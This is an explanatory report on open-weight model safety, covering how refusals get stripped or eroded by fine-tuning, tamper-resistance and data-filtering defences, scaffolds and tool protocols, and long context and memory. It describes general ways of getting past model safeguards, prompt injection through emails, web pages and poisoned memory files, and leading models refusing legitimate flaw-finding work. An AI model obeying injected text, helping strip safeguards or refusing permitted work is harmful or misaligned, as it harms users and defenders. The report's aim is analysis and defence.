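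For some models, removing the refusals makes only a modest difference because the safeguards were already easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but the result fits CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 never refused long tasks that involved building attacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic also tested a version of GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and that it complied with every harmful request.

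A model without safeguards is still more convenient for somebody planning an attack. The user does not have to find a new way around them for each request or worry that the model will refuse halfway through a long task. This matters most for agents, which may need to complete hundreds of steps.

It is harder to say how much real harm follows. Some of the information is available through a search engine, and a sceptic can argue that the model only saves time. Tech Against Terrorism tried to allow for this by comparing the answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar period. It found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. However, a single such answer was enough for a model to be counted, and the comparison did not test whether anyone could have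 carried out the instructions.

People also have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a counter-terrorism researcher says police could simulate possible attacks. Refusals can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading US models had declined to help. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told Michigan Public that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

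### How many stripped models are available

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. In May, Michigan Public counted more than 6,000 under one such label, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 in November 2025 by searching for two words. The three counts used different search terms, so they don't show whether the total rose or fell between November and July. The tenfold increase under a single label since 2024 is better evidence of growth.

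The number of labelled models is a poor guide to the number of distinct ones. Uploaders often publish the same model in several sizes and levels of compression, and some labels may exaggerate what the uploader did. But the counts leave out unlabelled and private models. Labelled models are also a small share of the total, less than 2% of even the roughly 350,000 models on Hugging Face in 2024.

Removing refusals now takes much less skill than it did. Michigan Public reports that new software can do it in as little as a few minutes, starting from two lines of instructions. The head of a security company said that a job once done by senior specialists at a leading AI company now requires only internet access and a laptop costing about $400. That must refer to small models, since a laptop at that price could not hold one the size of GLM-5.3. But anyone can download a larger model whose refusals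 somebody else has already removed. One uploader offers a version of GLM-5.3 that refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to the uploader's own tests.

There is little evidence about who uses these models, because they run on private machines. Michigan Public describes accounts on X that used them to make pornography and a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. These cases show that people with harmful aims try models whose safeguards have been removed, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the models helped.

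### Safeguards lost by accident

An organization that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work can weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. Suppose a hospital trains a model on thousands of discharge letters. The training adjusts the model's weights to make its letters more accurate, but the examples don't include refusals of dangerous requests. If some of the adjusted weights also support refusals, the model can start to refuse less often. The hospital will probably check the quality of the new letters, but it has little reason to test whether the model now explains how to misuse a drug.

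O'Brien and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model after circuit breaking had suppressed its knowledge of dangerous biology. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. When they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, it quickly began answering questions about the suppressed topics again. The text came from general articles, not specialist texts on those topics, so the knowledge had most likely been in the weights all along.

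Attackers can also exploit this accidental loss. They can weaken such a safeguard without obtaining any dangerous text, and the training data would look innocent to anyone who inspected it.

Other ordinary changes can also weaken a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues' list includes quantisation, merging two models, and pruning, which deletes less important weights. Users do all of these to save money or memory. The evidence does not show that every such change does damage, and a model may still refuse harmful requests after a careful one. But a business cannot assume that a modified model has the safeguards described in the original's model card.

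### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make safeguards last by training a model against simulated attempts to remove them. The training software repeatedly tampers with the model's weights or internal activity, then adjusts the weights so that the harmful ability stays suppressed. Developers can combine this training with circuit breaking.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that attackers can undo current defences in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, most fail within dozens of training steps and the best last several hundred.

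Defences against fine-tuning do better in their inventors' tests than against attackers, partly because a defence may be designed for only some training settings. A model that resists one kind of training can fail when the attacker changes the data, the length of training or which part of the model is trained. Defences that last longer often make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

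Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, or starting the defence during the first stage of training instead of adding it at the end. They also say there may be a fundamental limit, because later training may only make what a model has already learned harder to reach. They write that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is to make this hard enough to deter some people.

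### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals is not enough to give it knowledge it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. Software searched each document for terms on a list drawn up from specialist biology papers. If a document contained at least two of them, a small AI model classified whether its content was a real concern. More than 90% of documents passed the word search and needed no further check, which helped keep the filtering below 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the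 word search caught, about 8% of the text in the main part of training. That also removed a good deal of harmless biology, yet the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of facts that are relevant to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each answer separately, so that the models could not compare answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

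The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on relevant scientific text to try to teach them what they had missed. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it after up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, taught the filtered models nothing new about biological threats.

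The longest attacks, at ten thousand steps, took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which an attacker could rent for perhaps $100 to $200. Computing power is therefore a weak barrier, and the protection depends more on how hard it is to collect suitable text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. The researchers had registered to use a ready-made collection of some 24,000 papers. A biologist could probably assemble something similar from journals, but a novice might not know what to look for.

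The filtered models had another weakness, which was that they could use dangerous information when somebody put it in the context window. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone. But every defence in the study failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the correct facts harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit, and the models sometimes scored higher on the test afterwards.

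It is uncertain how well filtering would work on a leading model. The models in the study were small and answered single questions, whereas a large agent might work out the missing facts from the general science it had learned. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to show why one worked and another did not.

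Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field, but that it does not produce lasting refusals or politeness. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same understanding of software, so removing it would make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws. Filtering might not prevent hacking for long either, since GLM-5.3 improved so much through practice after its first stage of training.

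### Testing the worst case before release

If a developer cannot guarantee that safeguards will last, it can remove them itself before release and measure how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. To simulate an attack, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. According to the model card, even with OpenAI's own training methods, the altered model did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk in either field. Existing open-weight models already performed nearly as well as the altered model on most biology tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little to what people with harmful aims could already do.

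A test like this estimates what an attacker could gain if the model no longer refused any request, which informs the decision to release but does not make the model harder to alter. It is more useful for an open-weight model than a test of refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute calls it a crucial step before an open release.

The value of such a test depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its result was probably a reasonable upper estimate of what they could achieve in August 2025. But attackers can keep trying for years, using better training methods and data from newer models. The gains that Z.ai got from post-training in 2026 suggest that such an estimate can become outdated. OpenAI also set the risk threshold, ran the tests and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

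In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release. *Guardrails Under Test* likewise complains that no major developer of open-weight models has shown publicly whether its newest model resists having its refusals removed. It supports open release and calls open models among the most valuable developments in AI, but says developers should run this test first.

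### What a test of the original says about its derivatives

CAISI reported that the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai published refused most openly malicious cyber requests. The result does not apply to a version that somebody has trained to comply, and it may not hold for one that a business has fine-tuned for customer service.

Tests of ability carry over better, because a derivative usually inherits most of what the original could do. A regulator can use them to estimate the least a derivative is likely to be able to do, but not the most. GLM-5.2 built 39 working attacks on ExploitGym, and further training of the same base model raised the number to 130. Worst-case fine-tuning tests help estimate the upper limit, but only for the methods the testers thought to try.

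Most derivatives probably differ little from their originals. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, and testing the original should show fairly well what most of the compressed versions can do. But regulators worry most about the few derivatives that differ a lot. Casper and colleagues point out that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models would be expensive, especially if each test included further fine-tuning. Researchers can sometimes tell from a derivative's weights which model it came from, but someone still has to test how it behaves.

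Hugging Face's list also depends largely on what uploaders choose to publish and declare. The page showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. Anyone with one of those copies can add a LoRA correction at home and never post the altered model on a public site where a regulator could find it.

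## How tools turn a model into an agent its developer never tested

Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can give it new powers without changing its weights, by connecting it to a mailbox, a command line or a company database. The scaffold makes these connections, and whoever runs the scaffold decides what the model can reach and what it may do there.

### How a model uses a tool

Suppose an online shop wants its agent to look up orders. A programmer writes a small program that searches the order database, and gives the model this tool's name, a description of what it does and the input it needs, which is an order number. To use the tool, the model writes a call, which is the tool's name and an order number in a fixed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and returns the result to the model.

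Developers train models to write tool calls correctly, but they don't have to train them on each tool. A description explains each tool in ordinary language, so a model can use a service that did not exist when its training ended. The deployer decides what the model is permitted to do with these tools. If a shop connects a tool for cancelling orders, a mistaken call can cancel the wrong order.

Tool results also give outsiders a way to influence the agent. The scaffold puts an email or web page into the same context window as the user's instructions, and the model may obey a command that a stranger has hidden in the email or page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to SecurityBrief Asia, they say the risk changes when an agent can read sensitive information, receive messages from untrusted people and act on the outside world. Each capability is useful, and many deployers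 want all three.

### The Model Context Protocol

If every agent program needs its own connector for every service, ten programs and 1,000 services need 10,000 connectors. With a common standard, each program and each service needs only one connector, for a total of 1,010. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025) describes it as an attempt to keep customers from being locked in to one AI company, and reports that other leading developers adopted it.

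In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools to agents. It can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of the risks of such servers, the agent program first connects to the available servers, collects the names and descriptions of their tools, and adds these to the model's context. Tool calls then work as described above. In an example from *AgentBound* (2025), one server reads and writes files and another fetches web pages. A coding agent can use the first to read a program and the second to look up its documentation. The people who wrote the two servers need not know about each other or about the model.

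The number of tools has grown quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) identified about 177,000 that developers had published since the protocol's launch, mostly by searching the code-sharing site GitHub, so the count leaves out tools that companies keep private. According to a summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. "Action" tools, which change something in the world, rose from 27% to 65% of usage, measured by downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads don't show how often agents called each tool, but the rise suggests that people increasingly want agents to do more than look things up.

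The protocol's specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and its documentation notes that a local server runs with the user's permissions. A server installed to read a calendar may therefore be able to open the user's other files unless the user restricts it. In practice, an agent can use only a limited number of tools at once. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool descriptions and results usually share the limited space in the context window, so an agent with too many tools can run out of room before it finishes its task.

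### How a scaffold raises ability without retraining

A scaffold can also make a model better at tasks it could already attempt, mainly by catching mistakes. It can run a program's tests after each change, ask a second copy of the model to check the first, or send a failed step back for another try. If the model gets a step wrong with probability e, and the scaffold catches and repairs a share c of those errors, then over n steps

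chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no checking, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A scaffold that catches half the errors raises this to 61%, and one that catches 90% of them raises it to 90%. Catching half the errors also doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, from about 69 steps to 138. Retraining the model to make half as many errors would have the same effect.

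The formula assumes that errors are independent and repairable. But a second copy of a model may miss the same mistake as the first, and a scaffold cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

IBM has measured gains of this kind on office work. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) added a layer of written rules to the company's agent without retraining any model. Some rules supply step-by-step procedures or warnings about particular tools, while others block requests or require a person's approval. The table gives the share of tasks completed without and with the layer.

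| Model | 26 business-process tasks | 27 health-insurance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 49.2% → 82.3% | 75% → 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.5% → 66.2% | 70% → 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% → 68.5% | 81% → 96% |

On the business tasks, the open-weight model started level with Claude Opus 4.5 and finished well ahead of it. A separate trial with gpt-oss-120b shows that the gains came from a few added rules. Two rules raised the model's success rate from 46.2% to 71.8%, and five raised it to 78.2%. One rule made the agent decline questions its tools could not answer, another steered it away from unreliable data sources, and a third stopped it from taking counts from misleading summaries. These rules closely fit the faults of this test, so a company starting on unfamiliar work would probably see smaller gains. IBM was also testing its own product on only a few dozen tasks.

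### Finding software flaws with interchangeable models

In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, the security researcher Niels Provos tests whether a good scaffold lets ordinary models find previously unknown software flaws. Some people had thought this required a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In Provos's free scaffold, a coordinating agent reads a journal of the investigation and decides which specialised agent to start next. Each agent starts with an empty context window and reads files to catch up. The specialised agents form a theory about a flaw, then write a program to trigger it, which filters out false alarms.

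Provos's first test was a 27-year-old flaw in code that Provos had added to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw, but confirming it took Claude Opus 4.6 and some human guidance. After improvements to the scaffold, Provos switched the model to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 and changed nothing else. GLM-5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library and produced a working demonstration of it. An investigation used about 10 million tokens with either Claude model, costing $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens, but its lower price per token kept the cost close to Sonnet's.

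These runs show that an open-weight model can do serious security work in a good scaffold. They don't show how much of the gap with Opus the scaffold closed, because Provos did not test the models on the same set of flaws with and without it. A smaller Qwen model could not operate the scaffold, and Provos used Opus 4.7 to analyse how dangerous the 18-year-old flaw was. Hacktron, a security company, compared eight models directly by running them in its own scaffold and counting the real flaws each found in the same web application. The open-weight models found slightly fewer than the best closed ones.

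The gap may be wider for harder work. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried several models in its scaffold, in a test quoted by the newsletter ndurner. Leading models found interesting bugs but stopped before combining them into a complete attack, while Mythos Preview got further. A scaffold can catch mistakes and keep an investigation organised, but this one apparently couldn't get the other models to combine the bugs.

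High benchmark scores can also mislead. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes an independent researcher who ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. A model of this size, 27 billion parameters, takes up only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. With Claude Code, it scored 90.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, against a published 79.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the two scores came from different set-ups, and Sukhareva warns that models that beat Claude on benchmarks may not seem better to the developers who use them.

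Specialists disagree about how long scaffolds will remain this important. Cloudflare calls the scaffold "the bit that lasts" and advises companies to build one that accepts any model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a security firm that is removing parts of its scaffold because newer models can do the reasoning themselves. Both may be right, since a strong model needs less guidance but still needs software to run its tools and check its results.

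### Agent software that anyone can run

Users can now combine scaffolds and models from different companies with little effort. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was very easy to set up inside Claude Code. It was the first open-weight model that felt right to Lambert as a general agent in such software. However, Claude Code sometimes tried to send images to the model, which stalled the session until Lambert cleared it.

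OpenClaw is agent software that runs on the user's own computer, and it has spread quickly. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version under another name in November 2025. It takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram and works with models from several developers. Users can extend it with "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs. If the user also runs an open-weight model at home, no AI company handles the agent's requests.

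The program took off in late January 2026. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it attracted 2 million visitors and millions of installations within days, and that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. In April, Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that OpenClaw claimed more than 3 million users. By 26 August, the code had about 388,000 stars (bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies that other people can develop separately), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Neither number measures use, but the forks would prevent the maintainers from withdrawing the software.

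Users had good reasons to want it. One maintainer told GitHub that agents did his work while he played with his three small children. Self-hosted tools can also help defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in the team's own program. Both refused, and the team turned to open alternatives.

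Security problems appeared almost at once. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that the monitoring company Censys found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the public internet on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The project's instructions were to keep the service local or behind a secure connection. Attackers can't necessarily take over an exposed copy, but in March the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) warned of a flaw that let malicious websites hijack an agent running an older version without the user doing anything. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, though the centre had no reports of attacks on the state's own networks.

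Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, thinks critics exaggerate. He writes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The team closed 746 as invalid, including some whose only complaint was that the agent could run commands, and published 535, or almost five a day. Steinberger also disputes *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, because the researchers had switched off protections and given the agents broad access. He says OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so anyone else who can give the agent instructions shares its access.

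That is a fair objection to treating the results as typical, but users can choose the same settings, and the maintainers told GitHub that tighter restrictions bring complaints. A later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In some cases, permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next, or the software checked one action and then performed another. The project fixed all the flaws that needed action.

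In March, China's government warned agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several of them had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that staff could check and possibly remove them. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that for some employees the ban extended to personal phones on the company network. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments announced support for businesses built around the program. The Dutch data protection authority warned people against using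 such tools, while the head of its British counterpart called agentic AI a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

Companies mostly helped secure OpenClaw or built on it. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and supports the project, Nvidia contributed engineers, and Tencent pays full-time maintainers. Microsoft's chief executive compared the program to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a desktop product based on it. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made installation easier but still did not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer.

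### What a test of the model leaves out

Two people can run the same copy of GLM-5.3 in OpenClaw, one giving the agent access to a calendar and the other giving it access to a company's servers and bank account. The second agent can do far more damage, but a test of the weights gives the same result for both. Even a perfect test of the model would have missed the flaw behind the website hijack, because that flaw was in OpenClaw's code.

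Testers do use scaffolds, and AISI's models needed tools to attack simulated networks. But later deployers will choose tools that the testers did not. The 177,436 published tools form about 15.7 billion possible pairs, before counting different models, scaffolds and permissions. Nobody can test them all, and some dangers appear only when tools are combined, as when an agent reads a customer database and then leaks the data in an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and concluded that a safeguard in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop a malicious tool from secretly copying the files it handles.

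The people who build the parts each have a limited view of the assembled agent.

| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, refusals and tests before release | Tools, permissions and use, once others run the weights |
| Scaffold developer | The loop, default settings and approval steps | The models, tools and accounts that users add |
| Tool provider | The tool's code and description | The model, the other tools and the purpose of the task |
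| Deployer | The choice of parts and permissions | The model's training data and the inner workings of remote tools |

The deployer sees the most and can add safeguards that the model lacks, but can just as easily leave them out. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, IBM's rule layer blocked a request to delete every customer contact before the model received it. When a reworded request got past that rule, the agent wrote code to delete the database, but the layer paused for a person's approval before running it.

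An organisation may also be a deployer without knowing it. An employee can install an agent without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* found that its detector missed tool servers set up for individual projects because it read only the settings in the user's profile. Attackers can install an agent too. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a description of an attack on the coding assistant Cline, in which the compromised assistant passed its authority to a second agent that the programmer "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to".

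Public information does little to fill these gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents because basic questions, such as who makes the most influential ones and where people use them, had no clear answers. It focuses on the most widely deployed products, so it would not include an agent that someone assembles privately from downloaded parts.

Tests of models will remain useful, especially if PentesterLab's example is typical. As models need less help from scaffolds, a test with a simple scaffold should better indicate what they can do with a sophisticated one. But the test still can't show what a deployer will allow them to do, and a deployer can change that at any time by connecting another account.

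## How longer context windows change an agent without changing its model

A deployer can also change an agent by changing what the scaffold puts in its context window. Two copies of GLM-5.3 with identical weights can behave quite differently if one starts with an empty window and the other with a company's 300-page operating manual.

Inside the model, each layer compares every new token with the earlier ones and draws on those that seem relevant. To avoid processing the earlier text again each time, the software stores a set of numbers for every token in every layer in what is called the key-value cache. The cache and the computation needed to search it both grow with the length of the text, which kept early context windows short.

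### From six pages to ten novels

In mid-2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens, or roughly six pages. Epoch AI found that the longest context windows then grew about 30-fold a year. The table lists the context windows of some leading open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Released | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 4,000 |
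| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 130,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 1 million |

A million-token context window would hold about ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel. Longer windows are possible but expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, Google withheld a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost.

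A model can accept far more text than it can use well. Epoch AI also estimated the longest input at which each model still reached 80% accuracy on two long-input tests. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, about 4,900 for DeepSeek's R1, and about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best figure had risen more than 250-fold in nine months, so results from 2025 are a poor guide to current models.

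Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models that were current at the time and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as reproducing a string of repeated words. Newer models stay reliable up to greater input lengths. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro had to pick out one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text, it scored above 0.82 with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, but only 0.59 at a million.

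### Longer tasks

If each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens, a 4,000-token context window is full after two steps, a 131,072-token window after about 65 and a million-token window after 500. The scaffold then has to drop or summarise earlier steps, so the agent may repeat a failed attempt or forget a condition the user set.

Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card describes tests on command-line tasks with a 400,000-token window, in which the agent could take up to 600 turns over ten hours. For SWE-Marathon, a set of long software projects, the window was a million tokens. GLM-5.3 scored 42.5 on these projects and GLM-5.2 scored 19.4, although the two models share a base model and both offer a million-token window. A longer window lets an agent work on longer tasks, but much of what the agent does with it depends on training.

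Developers also decide what stays in the window. DeepSeek's V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so an agent partway through a job had to reconstruct what it had been doing. Hugging Face reports that V4 keeps this reasoning when the conversation involves tools.

A million-token context window can hold a much longer record of work as text than as images. Epoch AI assumes that an agent watching a computer screen takes in two images a second at 250 tokens each. At that rate, the agent would fill the window in about half an hour, and a 10-million-token window in about six hours. Epoch AI estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks in a day comes to about 100,000 tokens, so a million tokens would cover ten days.

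Agents can start to fail long before the context window is full. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, some stopped running the business properly and lost large sums while much of the window was still unused. Epoch AI also notes that a model can keep returning to its earlier mistakes in a long conversation, to the point that users prefer to start a new one.

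### Learning a task from the window

A model can learn a new task from examples or instructions in its context window. One test used talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained only on English text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) gives the size of the training text as 260 billion tokens. The researchers showed models of this kind a few randomly chosen functions in Python, a programming language that appeared about 60 years after the training text ends, and then gave them new problems to solve.

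The models solved some of the problems. *Introducing talkie* describes one success in which the model was given a function that moved each letter of a message five places along the alphabet. It wrote the function that moves them back, mainly by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest result, and the researchers allowed 100 attempts per problem. But the model can't have memorized the answer, so it must have used the examples.

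Learning a real job from a manual is harder. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 1,899 tasks that depended on material the models had probably never seen. Experts wrote or adapted the material, which included the laws of a fictional country and the technical documentation of a drone delivery system. The model had to use the drone documentation to turn an operator's requests into commands.

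The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. In a separate check without the material, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all of the ability came from what was in the window. The models did worst when they had to work out a rule from experimental data or act within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks. They often failed because they ignored what they had been given, not because they lacked room, since the inputs averaged about 10,400 tokens and never exceeded 65,000. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and later models may well do better.

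### Supplying knowledge that the developer left out

A deployer can also use the context window to supply facts that the developer kept out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use biology supplied this way. They had another model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. With the abstract in the window, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

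Getting around the filter through the context window is cheaper than retraining. The text collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning, along with related materials, cost its makers more than $200,000. To get the model to answer one question, a user only needs to put the right passage in the window.

However, each abstract contained the answer, so the experiment tested reading more than expertise. The low scores on CL-bench suggest that combining many documents into a working plan was much harder, at least for models of late 2025. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a person who can find the passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is weaker for an agent that can search thousands of papers and act on what it finds.

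The developer of a closed model could use the same property to leave sensitive biology out of the weights and let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply the database. Long inputs can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Notes that outlast the session

The contents of the window normally disappear when a session ends, so many scaffolds save notes in files and load them at the start of the next session. Suppose an office agent spends an hour discovering that the finance department rejects invoices without a project code. It writes this rule down, and every later session begins with the rule in the window. The user can add standing instructions to the same file, such as which customers to treat carefully or when to ask for approval.

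Over months, memory files can give an agent working habits that its developer never trained into it. The files are ordinary text, so a user can copy them to another agent or keep them when switching to a different model.

A written summary of a job may not capture the small judgements an experienced worker makes. Epoch AI suggests that agents could use idle time to reorganise what they have recorded, or store experience as a trained key-value cache, which could hold more detail than a summary. Such a cache would consist of numbers and would generally work only with the model that produced it.

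Mistakes and malicious instructions can persist just as useful habits do. Chu describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, even if nothing looks wrong at either point. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested for harm that builds up across sessions, so an agent could pass them all on its first day and still behave badly after a month of taking notes.

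### How much memory a long input takes

For a standard design, the size of the key-value cache is

memory in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

A head is one of several parts of a layer that compare tokens in parallel. The formula begins with 2 because each head stores both a key and a value for each token. The key helps the model find the token again, and the value is the information the model takes from it. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

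Models with around 70 billion parameters typically have 80 layers, 8 heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of memory, so a million tokens take about 328 gigabytes. That would fill more than two H200 chips before the user had loaded any weights, which take up only 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Newer designs reduce almost every term in the formula. In DeepSeek's V4 models, some layers merge every four tokens into a single entry, others merge every 128, and the software stores most of the numbers in one byte each instead of two. Hugging Face estimates that the cache is about 2% of the size needed by a standard design with 8 heads. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens is a tenth the size of the one its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

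In September 2026 DeepSeek shrank the cache further by letting several layers share one set of entries and storing each number in about half a byte. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a main cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in the company's first model.

| Design | Bytes per token | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | about 389,000 | 389 GB |
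| The worked example | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 GB |

These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they leave out a small extra store for the most recent tokens. Developers have to build the savings into a model during training, so somebody with an older model can't get most of them. Rounding the stored numbers to half a byte each would still cut the worked example to 82 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy.

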